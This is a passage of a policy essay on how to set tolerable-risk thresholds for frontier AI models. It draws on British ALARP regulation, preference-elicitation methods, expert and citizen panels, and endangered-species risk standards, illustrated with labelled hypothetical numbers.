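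HSE's framework combines the three approaches. Its upper limit protects everyone equally, and the "grossly disproportionate" test described earlier applies between the upper and lower limits. This rule is called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). HSE calls the risks between the limits tolerable rather than acceptable, because people put up with them to get some benefit and expect someone to keep managing them.

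An AI company could apply ALARP as follows. Suppose its model adds 0.01% a year to the chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. This amounts to ten expected deaths a year and is below the tolerable limit of 0.02%. A filter that costs $1 million a year would halve the added risk, preventing five expected deaths a year at $200,000 each. A government that values preventing a death at $10 million would require the filter, even though the model already meets the limit. If a measure prevented the same five deaths for $500 million, it would cost $100 million per death, and the company could reasonably refuse it. At $20 million per death, people would disagree about whether the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

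In British industry, the requirement to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) limits risk more than the Health and Safety Executive's upper limits do, which HSE admits "rarely bite". The limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year, but the death rate in construction in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000. AI companies would find ALARP harder to follow, since HSE normally judges what is practicable by established good practice, and AI has much less of that than construction. But ALARP would at least stop a company from treating the tolerable level of risk as an allowance to use up.

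### Asking people to make trade-offs

Where precedents don't fit and nobody agrees on prices, a panel's organisers can ask people directly what they would give up for less risk, though whom to ask is a separate problem. They should not ask how important safety is compared with cost. Nearly everyone will say safety is more important, and nobody could use that answer to decide whether to spend $50 billion to lower a risk from 0.0101% to 0.01%.

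Swing weighting avoids this by fixing the amounts first. The organisers state a worst and a best result for each thing that matters. The participant imagines that all of them are at their worst and chooses the one they would most like to move to its best. That improvement scores 100, and the participant rates the others against it. With invented ratings, the result might be:

| | Worst | Best | Rating |
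|---|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people | 0.1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Medical research projects delayed by a year | 1,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Yearly cost of safeguards | $500 million | $0 | 10 |

The improvement in the first row is 0.09 percentage points. If half an improvement is worth half as much, saving the research projects is worth 40% of that, or 0.036 points, and saving the money is worth 0.009 points. If safeguards would fully prevent a model's added risk but cost $500 million and delay all 1,000 projects, this participant should be willing to accept up to 0.045 percentage points of added risk a year to avoid the expense and delay. This tolerance can be used directly in the rule for capability thresholds.

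The organisers can also use paired choices to test the same trade-off. Option A has an added risk of 0.05% a year and delays no research. Option B has an added risk of 0.01% a year and delays 1,000 projects. If the participant picks B, the organisers lower the risk in A to 0.04%, then 0.03%, and so on until the participant can't decide. According to the swing ratings, that should happen at 0.046%. If it happens at 0.02%, the participant will accept only 0.01 percentage points of extra risk to avoid the delays, rather than the 0.036 implied by the ratings. The organisers can then show the participant both answers and ask which one they would like to change.

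The organisers can also use the ratings to work out how much a participant would pay to prevent a death. An added risk of 0.009 points means nine expected deaths a year, so this participant would pay $500 million to prevent nine deaths, or about $56 million each. The organisers can ask the participant whether they would spend as much per death on safer roads. They may have a good reason for treating attacks differently, and they should get the chance to give it. The organisers can also repeat the exercise with a much smaller reduction in risk, from 0.019% to 0.01%. This reduction is a tenth as large, so its rating should fall from 100 to 10 if the research stays at 40. Someone who still rates it 100 was probably reacting to the word "attack" rather than to the size of the risk.

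Questions about disasters of different sizes reveal a person's exponent. Someone who tolerates an attack with 1,000 deaths at 0.1% a year and one with 100,000 deaths at 0.001% has an exponent of 1. If they also say that large disasters are much worse per death, they have to change one of their answers. Someone who gives 0.01% for both has an exponent of zero, which means that the additional 99,000 deaths make no difference to them. Hardly anyone believes that, so the organisers should suspect that the person didn't take in the numbers.

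The wording of a question can reverse which option most people choose. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. Of those who read about lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another group read about the same options in terms of deaths, and 78% of them preferred the gamble to 400 certain deaths. A panel that asks only how many lives the safeguards would save, or only how many deaths would follow without them, may get a tolerance that depends on the wording. It should put each version to a different group and report both results if they differ.

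Very small probabilities are even harder to ask about. HSE suggests picturing one in a million as one grain in a pound of sugar, which contains about a million grains. This helps a little, but few people have a feel for the difference between one grain in a pound and one grain in ten pounds. The period over which a risk is stated also matters. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1 in 125 over an 80-year life, and a person may accept the first and reject the second without noticing that they are the same risk.

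The organisers can partly avoid the problem by asking people to compare harms as if they had already happened. For example, they can ask how many separate road deaths would be as bad as one epidemic that killed 100,000 people. If someone answers a million, each death in the epidemic counts ten times as much as a road death. In the earlier break-even example, that weight lowers the tolerance from 0.02% to 0.002% a year, without anyone having to judge whether 0.002% feels small.

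### Extinction, consent and people who get no benefit

None of these methods works for human extinction. Suppose an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Nobody's individual risk would exceed the British limit for the public, but humanity would have about a 1% chance of dying out within a century. Cost-benefit analysis at $10 million per death would put the loss at $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year, and that excludes everyone who would have been born later. Counting them could multiply the loss by a thousand or a million, depending on assumptions about how long humanity will last and whether people who never exist have lost anything. With a loss that large, even a tiny reduction in its probability would justify almost any expense.

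HSE accepts that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however small the likelihood. Many people would put extinction in that category. But a panel can't use "no risk at all" as its rule, because experts can't show that a probability is zero. A decision-maker who considers extinction too extreme to risk still has to say how much testing would be enough and how low the estimated probability must be. It is better to set that figure separately and openly than to extend a formula used for chemical plants to 8 billion deaths, where it may not be meaningful.

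Consent is a separate problem, because a climber who accepts a 1 in 100 risk of death hasn't given anyone permission to impose that risk on the climber's neighbours. Setting a lower limit for people who haven't chosen a risk makes them less likely to die, but it doesn't obtain their consent. HSE remarks that building a dam endangers the people nearby while others further away share the benefits. A frontier AI model could endanger far more people who don't benefit from it, since an epidemic it helped cause would also reach people who have never used a computer.

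A cost-benefit total doesn't show whether the people at risk also benefit. If a model brings its users $1 billion of benefits and causes $100 million of expected harm to people who get nothing from it, the total is strongly positive. The users could in theory compensate those people and still be better off, but usually nobody makes them do it, and nobody can compensate people who die. A panel can at least ask its experts to estimate the risk to people who don't benefit separately, and let the decision-maker set a limit for that risk. Koessler and colleagues note that US rules for oil and gas facilities do something similar by setting stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

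People in the future can't consent either. Economists usually discount later costs, and at 3% a year a death a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a death today. HSE reports that the nuclear industry rejected discounting for health effects and aimed to protect future people at least as well as those alive now. An AI panel that looks more than a few years ahead should ask for an explicit decision on whether to discount, because a discount rate buried in a spreadsheet can greatly change the level of risk that counts as tolerable.

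### What the proposals for AI contain

Recent AI proposals are better at describing harms than at specifying how much risk is tolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination. A model crosses its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as the internet and scientific literature. The paper defines "substantial" as more than merely detectable. Its examples of more precise thresholds give the percentages as x, y and z, for regulators to fill in. Leaving them blank is honest, since the choice isn't the researchers' to make, but a panel that adopted the recommendations would still need a way to choose the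 numbers.

Because estimates are uncertain and safeguards unreliable, Raman and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety, for example by setting a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. They also suggest that a company could compare the threshold with either the average result of a trial or the upper end of its range. Suppose the threshold is an improvement of 10 percentage points in novices' success, and a trial finds 8, with a range from 2 to 14. The model would pass on the average but fail on the upper end, and Raman and colleagues would then want a larger trial. Each precaution is sensible on its own, but a panel that adopted them all would compound its caution, as in the earlier examples.

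Raman and colleagues also write that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit can justify them. That position suits some outcomes, such as the death of most of humanity, but they define risk to include likelihood, so a terrible outcome alone doesn't make a risk intolerable. They partly concede this when they say novices' access to weapons knowledge might seem tolerable if the chance of using it successfully were close to zero. They choose a strict threshold anyway because nobody has reliable estimates of that chance. That is a defensible view about which error is worse, but a government more worried about losing research could defend a different one.

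Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the US government run an exercise for AI catastrophes like the one it uses for terrorism insurance. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers in the market to estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. In an earlier model of an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

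This would give a panel much better figures for the severity of an attack, which experts now often have to guess. It wouldn't give a tolerance, and the insurers don't estimate how likely the scenario is. They also count mainly the losses their policies cover, so the death of an uninsured passer-by may add nothing to the total. If a panel replaced the $1 trillion in the break-even example with $240 billion, the tolerance would rise from 0.02% to 0.083% a year. The panel should add the uninsured losses before using such a figure.

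*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and more theoretical proposal, includes the probabilities. It suggests that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Keeping the teams separate is a good idea because a writer who has spent weeks on a vivid catastrophe is a poor judge of its probability. The proposal is meant for harms that nobody has thought of yet, and each new scenario leaves slightly fewer of them. The harms still not thought of have no cost estimate, so a total based on known scenarios will be too low by an unknown amount.

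Others would make developers pay for the risk they create. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, with a government agency estimating how bad various disasters would be. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors would demand higher interest from developers with weaker safety practices. Such charges would discourage carelessness, but a developer that could afford them could go ahead at any level of risk unless somebody also set a maximum.

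Insurers may not yet be able to price AI risk reliably. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that they lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. In October, Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic had told prospective shareholders its cover may be insufficient for the scale of harm an AI incident could cause, and that insurers may lack the capacity to provide more. Victims and taxpayers would bear any loss beyond what the insurers and the company could pay, so a premium that covered only the insured part would understate the cost of the risk.

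## Who should supply each judgment and how the parts are joined

Swing weighting can turn a person's preferences into a tolerance, but a panel still has to know whose preferences to use. The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, gave an influential answer in a 1983 report nicknamed the red book. Scientists would assess a risk, keeping values out as far as possible, and give officials a short summary of the results, called a risk characterization. Officials would then manage the risk, and the public would have its say at that stage. Douglas, in *Inserting the Public into Science*, contrasts this with a 1996 report in which the Council let the public into the scientific work as well.

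### Strict division and the science court

The 1983 division resembles the one Hammond and Adelman used in Denver, and it appeals partly because everyone can see who is responsible for what. If a minister decides that an added risk of 0.05% a year is tolerable, voters can blame the minister. The virologists have less reason to skew their estimates towards a decision that isn't theirs to make.

In the 1970s American scientists discussed a stricter version, the science court. Experts on opposite sides of a controversy would argue only about the facts before scientifically trained judges, who would leave the policy to others. Before the hearing, a referee would have both sides write down their factual claims and identify the ones they disputed. The sociologist Allan Mazur tried to find out whether a referee could do this with people who disliked each other. *Separating Disputes over Facts from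 Disputes over Values*, by Mazur, Marino and Becker, describes the attempt.

The dispute was about very high-voltage power lines in upstate New York and Minnesota. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, of a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, thought the lines' electric and magnetic fields might harm people. Four other experts had publicly argued that the fields were not hazardous. The two sides had been in conflict since 1974 with almost no direct contact. When Mazur wrote asking for a list of disputed facts, only Marino and Becker sent one. They claimed that such fields can affect the human body, that the lines are likely to do so, and that nobody can show the effects to be harmless.

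The other side complained that these claims were untestable, because disproving that a field "can" have an effect would require ruling out every conceivable effect. Mazur passed the complaints on to Marino and Becker, who revised their claims. They now predicted that people exposed to a specified 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, behaviour and the working of the heart and nerves, and they gave examples of measurements for each. Three of the four opponents commented. Two found the new claims precise enough to deny, and the third suggested further improvements. Marino and Becker had also thought one opponent considered any effect impossible, but that expert denied it during the exchange.

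An AI panel could use a referee in the same way, to turn claims such as "this model could help terrorists" and "this model poses no meaningful risk" into predictions that a trial could test.

Mazur failed to arrange a debate, though, because the experts who defended the power lines refused to take part in a science court. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science", and others feared that a hearing would give Marino undeserved credibility or go wrong. AI companies might well refuse for the same reasons, and they also hold most of the test results. A regulator that wants a hearing on the facts therefore needs the power to demand the evidence.

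Critics of strict division, including Douglas, usually object that it hides the value choices inside the assessment from the officials who rely on it. Marino and Becker, with Mazur, reply that the separation need not be total, and that values can stay in a factual statement if every side shares them or if they are too subtle to affect the decision. This is a good answer for a handful of borderline test results, but it doesn't cover the choice of baseline, which changed the marginal risk twentyfold in the earlier example. A value that all the panel's members share may also be controversial outside the panel. For example, if they all work on AI, they may agree without discussion that slower AI research is a serious drawback.

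### Repeated exchange between experts and the public

In its 1996 report, *Understanding Risk*, the National Research Council described risk analysis as a continual exchange between analysis and deliberation. Experts analyse the risk using rigorous methods that other experts can repeat, and people deliberate by discussing the issue together. The deliberation determines what the experts should analyse, and the analysis informs the deliberation. Risk characterization had been a summary at the end of the scientific work, but the Council wanted it to shape the whole study from the start.

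Douglas supports this approach because scientists have to make value choices throughout their work, and the public ought to influence those choices. Douglas's best example comes from Valdez, Alaska. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a citizens' council and the oil industry spent years in a distrustful stand-off. By 1995 they disagreed about what kind of tugs would best prevent another spill. They and the government agencies jointly paid for a single study, instead of commissioning rival ones, and directed it through a committee that met fifteen times. The committee decided the existing shipping records weren't good enough and helped the researchers get better data. All sides accepted the result, and one of the new tugs went into service in 1997.

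A similar attempt failed at Hanford, the Washington State site where the US government had made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy gave local people and Native American tribes seats on the team that would assess the risk to the Columbia River. They proposed a citizens' board with the power to approve every assumption before the analysts used it. The department split the project in two, backed the part its own contractor was doing, and eventually repudiated the part the citizens had worked on.

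The citizens' council in Valdez helped fund and direct the study, whereas the department at Hanford could reject anything it didn't like. An AI company that invites outsiders to advise its panel, without promising to do anything with their advice, is more like the department at Hanford.

Repeated exchange could let people with a stake in the outcome pressure the experts. For example, a board that approves every assumption could reject those that lead to inconvenient estimates. A panel can reduce this danger by controlling when the exchange happens. Outsiders can help choose the harms, the baseline and the main assumptions before the experts begin. The experts then make their estimates privately, without knowing anyone's risk tolerance. If the results raise a new question, the organisers can start another round, but anyone who revises an earlier answer must give a written reason.

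Time is a harder problem, because fifteen meetings could easily take longer than the gap between two AI model releases. The panel can partly avoid this by assessing capability levels instead of particular models, so that one long study can apply to several releases.

### Renn's three-step procedure

*Public Participation in Decision Making* (Renn, Webler and colleagues, 1993) describes a more structured arrangement that gives stakeholders, experts and ordinary citizens different jobs. German planners had used it many times for problems ranging from town planning to rules for information technology.

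The stakeholders are organised groups that the decision affects. Analysts interview each group and arrange its concerns in a "value tree", with general values at the top and measurable indicators at the bottom. They then merge the trees into one. The joint tree can include concerns that some groups consider irrelevant, because those groups can give them zero weight. For an AI threshold, a hospital association might add the number of intensive-care beds that an epidemic would fill, and a patients' group might add the delay to new drugs.

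Experts then rate each option on each indicator in groups of three or four, and the groups whose ratings are furthest from the median must defend them to all the experts. The organisers reshuffle the groups and repeat the exercise until the ratings stop changing. This produces a profile of each option with the range of defensible expert opinion and the reasons for any dissent. The process takes a day or two, whereas an ordinary Delphi study may take months, but the experts lose their anonymity. For AI thresholds, the private final estimates of the IDEA protocol are probably worth the extra time.

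Finally, panels of 20 to 25 randomly selected citizens weigh the options. They meet for three to five days, usually with pay or leave from work, and hear experts and stakeholders as witnesses. Renn and colleagues keep this job away from the stakeholders because each group would be tempted to adjust its weights until its favourite option won. In *Public Participation in Hazard Management*, Renn, Webler and Johnson observe that professionals mainly judge a risk by its expected losses, while the public also cares about long-term effects, unfair distribution and a lack of personal control. This is a reason not to leave the job to experts either, since they might give those concerns no weight.

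According to Douglas, the procedure can produce impressive agreement. In one case, citizens were willing to approve an unpopular facility in their own community. But Douglas objects that experts and citizens never really work together, so it is unclear how far public values shape the analysis. This is only partly true of the 1993 version, in which stakeholders approve the indicators and citizens can add concerns and question the experts. However, the experts have finished most of their work by the time the citizens meet. The organisers could keep the experts available for another round after the citizens' first session. Douglas also objects that authorities can ignore the citizens' recommendations and sometimes have. No change to the procedure can fix that unless the authority commits itself in advance.

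### Conditional advice

The economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch have proposed another arrangement for climate assessments, in which experts act as mapmakers and policy makers as navigators. The experts describe several routes to different climate goals, including the costs and side effects of each, but recommend none of them. The policy makers may then reconsider a goal. If a route would turn vast areas of farmland over to energy crops, for example, they might decide that the goal is too ambitious or that they need a different route.

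A threshold panel can give the same kind of advice with sentences such as "If you accept a risk of up to 0.02% a year, safeguards should start at level 3." This lets the panel begin before anyone has said how much risk they would accept.

However, a panel can influence the choice of tolerance by leaving out some of the options. A tolerance of 0.02% looks moderate if the panel also shows the consequences of 0.05% and 0.005%, but reckless if the other two are 0.005% and 0.001%. The panel can avoid this by including a tolerance for each threshold that could result. With four capability levels there are only five possible answers, including the answer that none of the four needs safeguards. The panel still has to decide which side effects to report, and Renn's value trees are a good way to make that decision.

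These arrangements are therefore easier to combine than their supporters' disagreements suggest. An AI panel could let stakeholders choose what to measure, collect experts' estimates privately, and report them conditionally, but this would leave open who should decide how much risk to tolerate.

### What 166 experts said about who should decide

In late 2024, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD asked experts how to set thresholds for advanced AI. They invited 379 people, mainly from the OECD's network of AI specialists, and 166 took part. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) reports the average answers on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

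| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders, such as governments, AI companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of the survey's 98 statements, the experts disagreed most with the one that would leave thresholds to AI companies alone. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44).

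The support for stakeholder panels is harder to interpret because the question covered all of threshold-setting. Some respondents may have wanted affected people to help choose the tolerance, and others may mainly have wanted academics to check the companies' estimates. When Schuett and colleagues asked who should provide input, respondents gave academic and research institutions 1.43, the people most affected by the risks 1.04, and the public 0.66. Some respondents worried that the public knows too little about the technology. That would be a good reason to exclude the public from judgments about r(k), but a much weaker one to exclude it from judgments about t.

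The experts were lukewarm about every way of justifying a risk threshold:

| What a risk threshold should rest on | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Expert opinions | 0.63 |
| Thresholds from other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| The risks people already accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

In the questionnaire, "expert opinions" meant asking a varied group of experts how much risk they would accept. That is a value judgment, although the label suggests a factual one. It was the most popular justification by a very small margin, even though experts have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable. I expect a sample of citizens would rank it lower.

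Private-sector respondents were also neutral on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other respondents tended to agree (0.70). Companies may have good technical reasons for their position, since risk estimates are unreliable. But a company that sets capability thresholds without basing them on risk thresholds also does not have to say how much risk it accepts.

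The sample limits what we can conclude from these figures. About 60% of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France, and nearly all worked on AI or AI policy. The survey can't settle who has the right to decide, though it can show what such people think.

### Choosing a source for the tolerance

AI companies know the most about what safeguards cost and which customers they would inconvenience, but they profit from a lax threshold while other people bear most of the risk. In the earlier break-even example, a company that counted only its own losses had a tolerance a hundred times higher than the government's. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself even when its leaders are sincerely worried, and that outside monitoring works in banking only because the government can impose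 serious penalties. A company should be free to choose a stricter tolerance than the law requires, but companies are a poor choice to set the legal limit.

A regulator is better placed because it can compare AI with other dangers, revise a figure when circumstances change and explain its reasons, as the HSE did for nuclear power. However, its officials are unelected and may come to share the companies' views. A legislature has a stronger claim to decide how much risk to impose on everyone, but it works slowly, and legislators often prefer a word like "unreasonable" to a number that an opponent could quote. It makes sense for the legislature to set an upper limit, or at least name the body that must set one, and for the regulator to work out the details within that limit.

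Elected governments don't always share the public's view of AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five US polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown. The polls are a reason to ask the public more carefully, but nobody could calculate a risk tolerance from them, because they don't show how much medical research or economic growth people would give up for a given reduction in risk.

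The experts in the OECD survey liked mixed panels of companies, officials and campaigners best. Renn and Schweizer (2008), in *Inclusive Risk Governance*, similarly want to involve everyone who can contribute knowledge or values. A mixed panel is very good at noticing harms that a narrower group would miss. It is less good at choosing a number, because its members have positions to defend and may settle on a figure that each can justify to the people they represent. Renn's division of labour suggests having a mixed panel list the concerns and someone with less at stake weight them.

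### The case for a citizens' assembly

In a citizens' assembly, which is similar to Renn's citizen panels but larger, randomly selected people study an issue and make recommendations. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 essay, argues that assemblies are well suited to saying how much risk a society is prepared to bear, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes access to dangerous information. It also proposes that assemblies set limits on emergency action in advance and judge afterwards whether officials stayed within them.

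*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, adds an argument about competition. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go after the hare. Similarly, a company or country might prefer a shared slowdown to a race but keep racing because it doesn't trust the others to slow down.

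Landemore and Tang conclude that rivals need verification and a witness they all believe. If the companies engage the evaluators and set the thresholds themselves, the evaluations can't reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

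This is a strong argument against letting each company choose its own tolerance, because a rival can't know whether the company chose it to be safe or to be first. It is weaker as an argument that an assembly would solve the problem. A government that accepted an assembly's figure of 0.02% would still need to trust the estimate that a foreign model's risk was below it, and an assembly can't create that trust. No government would be obliged to follow the assembly's recommendation either.

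Speed is another difficulty. Landemore's earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes starting with a worldwide consultation, run by AI models within months, followed by live online deliberation, and then national assemblies and a global one if there is time. Landemore admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy and that AI models may reduce the diversity of people's moral views when summarising them. AI companies would also be running a consultation about limits on themselves. And asking what AI should never be allowed to do produces principles, so the organisers would have to add questions about trade-offs to find out how much risk people would tolerate.

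Small assemblies can also give the wrong answer by chance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that they have usually had only tens or hundreds of members. Suppose 40% of the public would prefer the stricter of two tolerances, and discussion changes nobody's mind. A random panel of 25 people would still have a majority for the stricter one about 15% of the time, and a panel of 100 less than 2% of the time. An AI threshold is important enough that an organiser using Renn's small panels should run several and compare their answers.

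The most serious worry is that citizens will do whatever the experts tell them. *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?* (Bagenstos, 2026) studies a commission of randomly selected citizens that redrew Michigan's electoral districts. Bagenstos, who helped draft the amendment that created the commission, considers its first round a success overall, and its maps were exceptionally fair to both parties. But its voting-rights experts wrongly told the commissioners to keep the Black share of the voting-age population between 35% and 45% in certain districts. The commissioners followed this advice against their own judgment and despite loud objections from Detroit residents, and a federal court struck down several districts.

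The Michigan rules kept party insiders out but placed no similar limits on experts, and the commission hired only one outside voting-rights lawyer. An assembly on AI risk should hear from several experts who disagree, see their separate estimates as well as the pooled one, and be told which questions the experts can't answer for it. With those precautions, I think an assembly is the best source of a recommended tolerance, and a legislature or regulator should have to adopt the recommendation or explain publicly why not.

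### What the panel hands over

Whoever chooses the tolerance needs a report that shows what each option would lead to. For experts A and B, whose estimates differed tenfold at every level, the report's central table could look like the one below. It uses the geometric mean of their estimates for an attack that kills 100,000 people, with the range between B's and A's estimates in brackets.

| Tolerance, per year | Safeguards start at | Highest added risk from a model without them | Expected deaths a year from that risk |
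|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32% or more | None of the four levels | 0.32% (0.1% to 1%) | 320 (100 to 1,000) |
| 0.032% to 0.32% | Level 4 | 0.032% (0.01% to 0.1%) | 32 (10 to 100) |
| 0.0032% to 0.032% | Level 3 | 0.0032% (0.001% to 0.01%) | 3 (1 to 10) |
| 0.00032% to 0.0032% | Level 2 | 0.00032% (0.0001% to 0.001%) | 0.3 (0.1 to 1) |
| Below 0.00032% | Level 1 | None | None |

The bands make the decision easier because nobody has to argue over 0.02% versus 0.005% when both lead to level 3. A real report would add columns for the cost of the safeguards, the research they would delay and anything else on the stakeholders' list. It should also repeat the table for each expert's estimates. The limits of the bands are about three times higher on A's figures and three times lower on B's.

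Next, the panel should report whether facts or values move the threshold more. Only the ratio of r(k) to t matters in the threshold rule, so the panel can compare the two spreads directly. The tolerances in the earlier examples ran from 0.002% to 0.05%, a 25-fold range. The middle 80% of the distribution calculated from the experts' estimates covered a range of about 190-fold. A and B were only ten times apart, but that gap understates the uncertainty because both may be wrong. Each level multiplies the risk by ten, so uncertainty about the facts could move the threshold by two or three levels and the choice of tolerance by one or two. In this case, another laboratory trial would probably be more useful than another public debate, though with better evidence the debate could easily be more useful.

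The report also needs a record of who chose what, and when. An invented one might begin:

| Choice | Who made it | When | Effect of the main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count attacks that kill 100,000 people | Regulator, after hearing stakeholders | Before the estimates | Smaller attacks would need their own table |
| Compare with a world that has no model above level 1 | Regulator | Before the estimates | A baseline that included rivals' models would make the added risk look smaller |
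| Pool by geometric mean | Panel | Before the estimates | The ordinary average would make the threshold one level stricter at 0.05%, but not at 0.02% |
| Tolerate 0.02% a year | Minister, on a citizens' assembly's advice | After reading the table | A tolerance of 0.05% would move the threshold from level 3 to level 4 |

The timing column shows whether anyone chose a baseline after seeing the estimates, and the last column shows which choices are worth debating.

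### When nobody will name a tolerance

Authorities may refuse to choose a tolerance, since a politician who accepts three expected deaths a year risks criticism in the press. The panel shouldn't quietly choose for them, but it can still publish the table and any advice that holds for every tolerance under serious consideration. For example, if nobody would defend an added risk of 0.32% a year, the panel can say that level 4 models need safeguards without knowing anyone's exact tolerance.

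The panel can also point out that refusing to decide amounts to accepting the current risk. If companies currently apply safeguards only from level 4, society is already accepting the 0.032% risk from level 3 models, and the panel can ask the responsible minister to confirm or change that in writing.

Sometimes a company needs a threshold before anyone has said how much risk is tolerable. The panel can then offer a temporary one, labelled as a placeholder, with the name of whoever adopted it and an expiry date. There is a good case for making it strict if the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), because nobody can recall them afterwards. If the company can withdraw the model, the downsides of delay deserve more weight. If the panel's members want to suggest a tolerance, they should each write one down separately and publish the full set under the heading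 "members' personal preferences", next to the answers of a few hundred non-experts.

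## How to tell when a panel has made value choices unannounced

Publishing members' preferences separately works only if the members recognise them as preferences. US endangered species law is a good place to study what happens when they don't. The Endangered Species Act requires officials to decide whether a species needs protection "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available". It defines an endangered species as one "in danger of extinction", but it doesn't say how much danger is enough. A biologist can estimate that a species has a 3% chance of dying out within a century. Whether 3% justifies protection is a value judgment, even though the law treats the whole decision as scientific.

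### Grizzly bears near Yellowstone

In March 2016 the US Fish and Wildlife Service announced that it intended to end federal protection for the grizzly bears around Yellowstone National Park. Researchers had surveyed experts on the question in December 2014, and they described the results in *Scientific Judgment, USFWS and the Fate of Yellowstone's Grizzlies* (Government Executive, 2016). They contacted 593 people who had recently published research on grizzly or brown bears, and 211 replied. The respondents rated the likelihood and severity of seven threats to the bears and recommended a legal status. Of the 172 who made a definite recommendation, 74% wanted protection to continue.

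The experts' recommendations varied with their employer but not with their level of expertise. Those who worked for state or federal wildlife agencies were two to three times as likely as academics to recommend ending protection. Members of the Wildlife Society, which had publicly supported ending protection since 2011, were also more likely to recommend it than members of other professional societies.

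In *Expert judgment and uncertainty regarding the protection of imperiled species*, Heeren, Karns and colleagues (2016) found that experts who rated the threats to a species as more serious were more likely to recommend protection. The correlation was strong, but it disappeared when the analysis also accounted for experts' values about human use of wildlife and their expectations of what their peers would think. Those two factors had the most influence on the recommendations.

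This doesn't show that values distorted the experts' view of the threats. Recommending a legal status requires a value judgment, so values ought to affect the answer. But officials who treat such recommendations as science will unknowingly receive the experts' values and guesses about their colleagues.

The vanishing correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Experts who have read the same alarming data will probably rate the threats as serious and expect their colleagues to agree. Their expectations then partly reflect the data, so adjusting for them in a statistical model may hide a real effect of the threats.

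### How 5% in 100 years became a standard

Many biologists count a species as endangered if it has at least a 5% chance of dying out within 100 years. Thompson, Maguire and Regan trace the history of that figure in *Evaluation of Two Approaches to Defining Extinction Risk*. An early proposal was 1% in 1,000 years, which its author called tentative. Other researchers soon used 5% in 100 years, in one case "for purposes of illustration", and it was also described as an "arbitrary criterion". It then became something of a standard. If the yearly risk is constant, the standard permits about 50 times as much risk per year as the early proposal. It also gives full weight to an extinction in year 99 and none to one in year 101.

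A working group at the US fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries, tried to make such choices explicit. In *Recommendations to NOAA Fisheries*, DeMaster, Angliss and colleagues (2004) called the cut-off probability and the time horizon "policy parameters" because their values are a matter of public policy. Scientists would estimate each species' prospects, and a separate standard would specify how much risk justified protection, how soon the danger had to be, and how certain the estimates had to be. This is the same division as between r(k) and t for an AI threshold.

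Most of the group's members then chose one set of parameters themselves, recommending that a species count as "threatened", the law's less serious category, if it had more than a 50% chance of becoming endangered within 20 years. Some members wanted a lower probability and a longer period. The majority thought the law's wording was fairly clear on this point, which is at least an argument about law rather than biology. They also called the recommendation preliminary and recorded the dissent, so a reader can see the choice and disagree with it.

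The value judgment was much harder to see in another of the group's proposals. It defined a species as endangered if its population falls below the level at which small numbers themselves become a handicap, for example because animals can't find mates. DeMaster and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this level involves a policy about how much extinction risk is too much, even though the definition sounds purely biological and doesn't mention such a policy.

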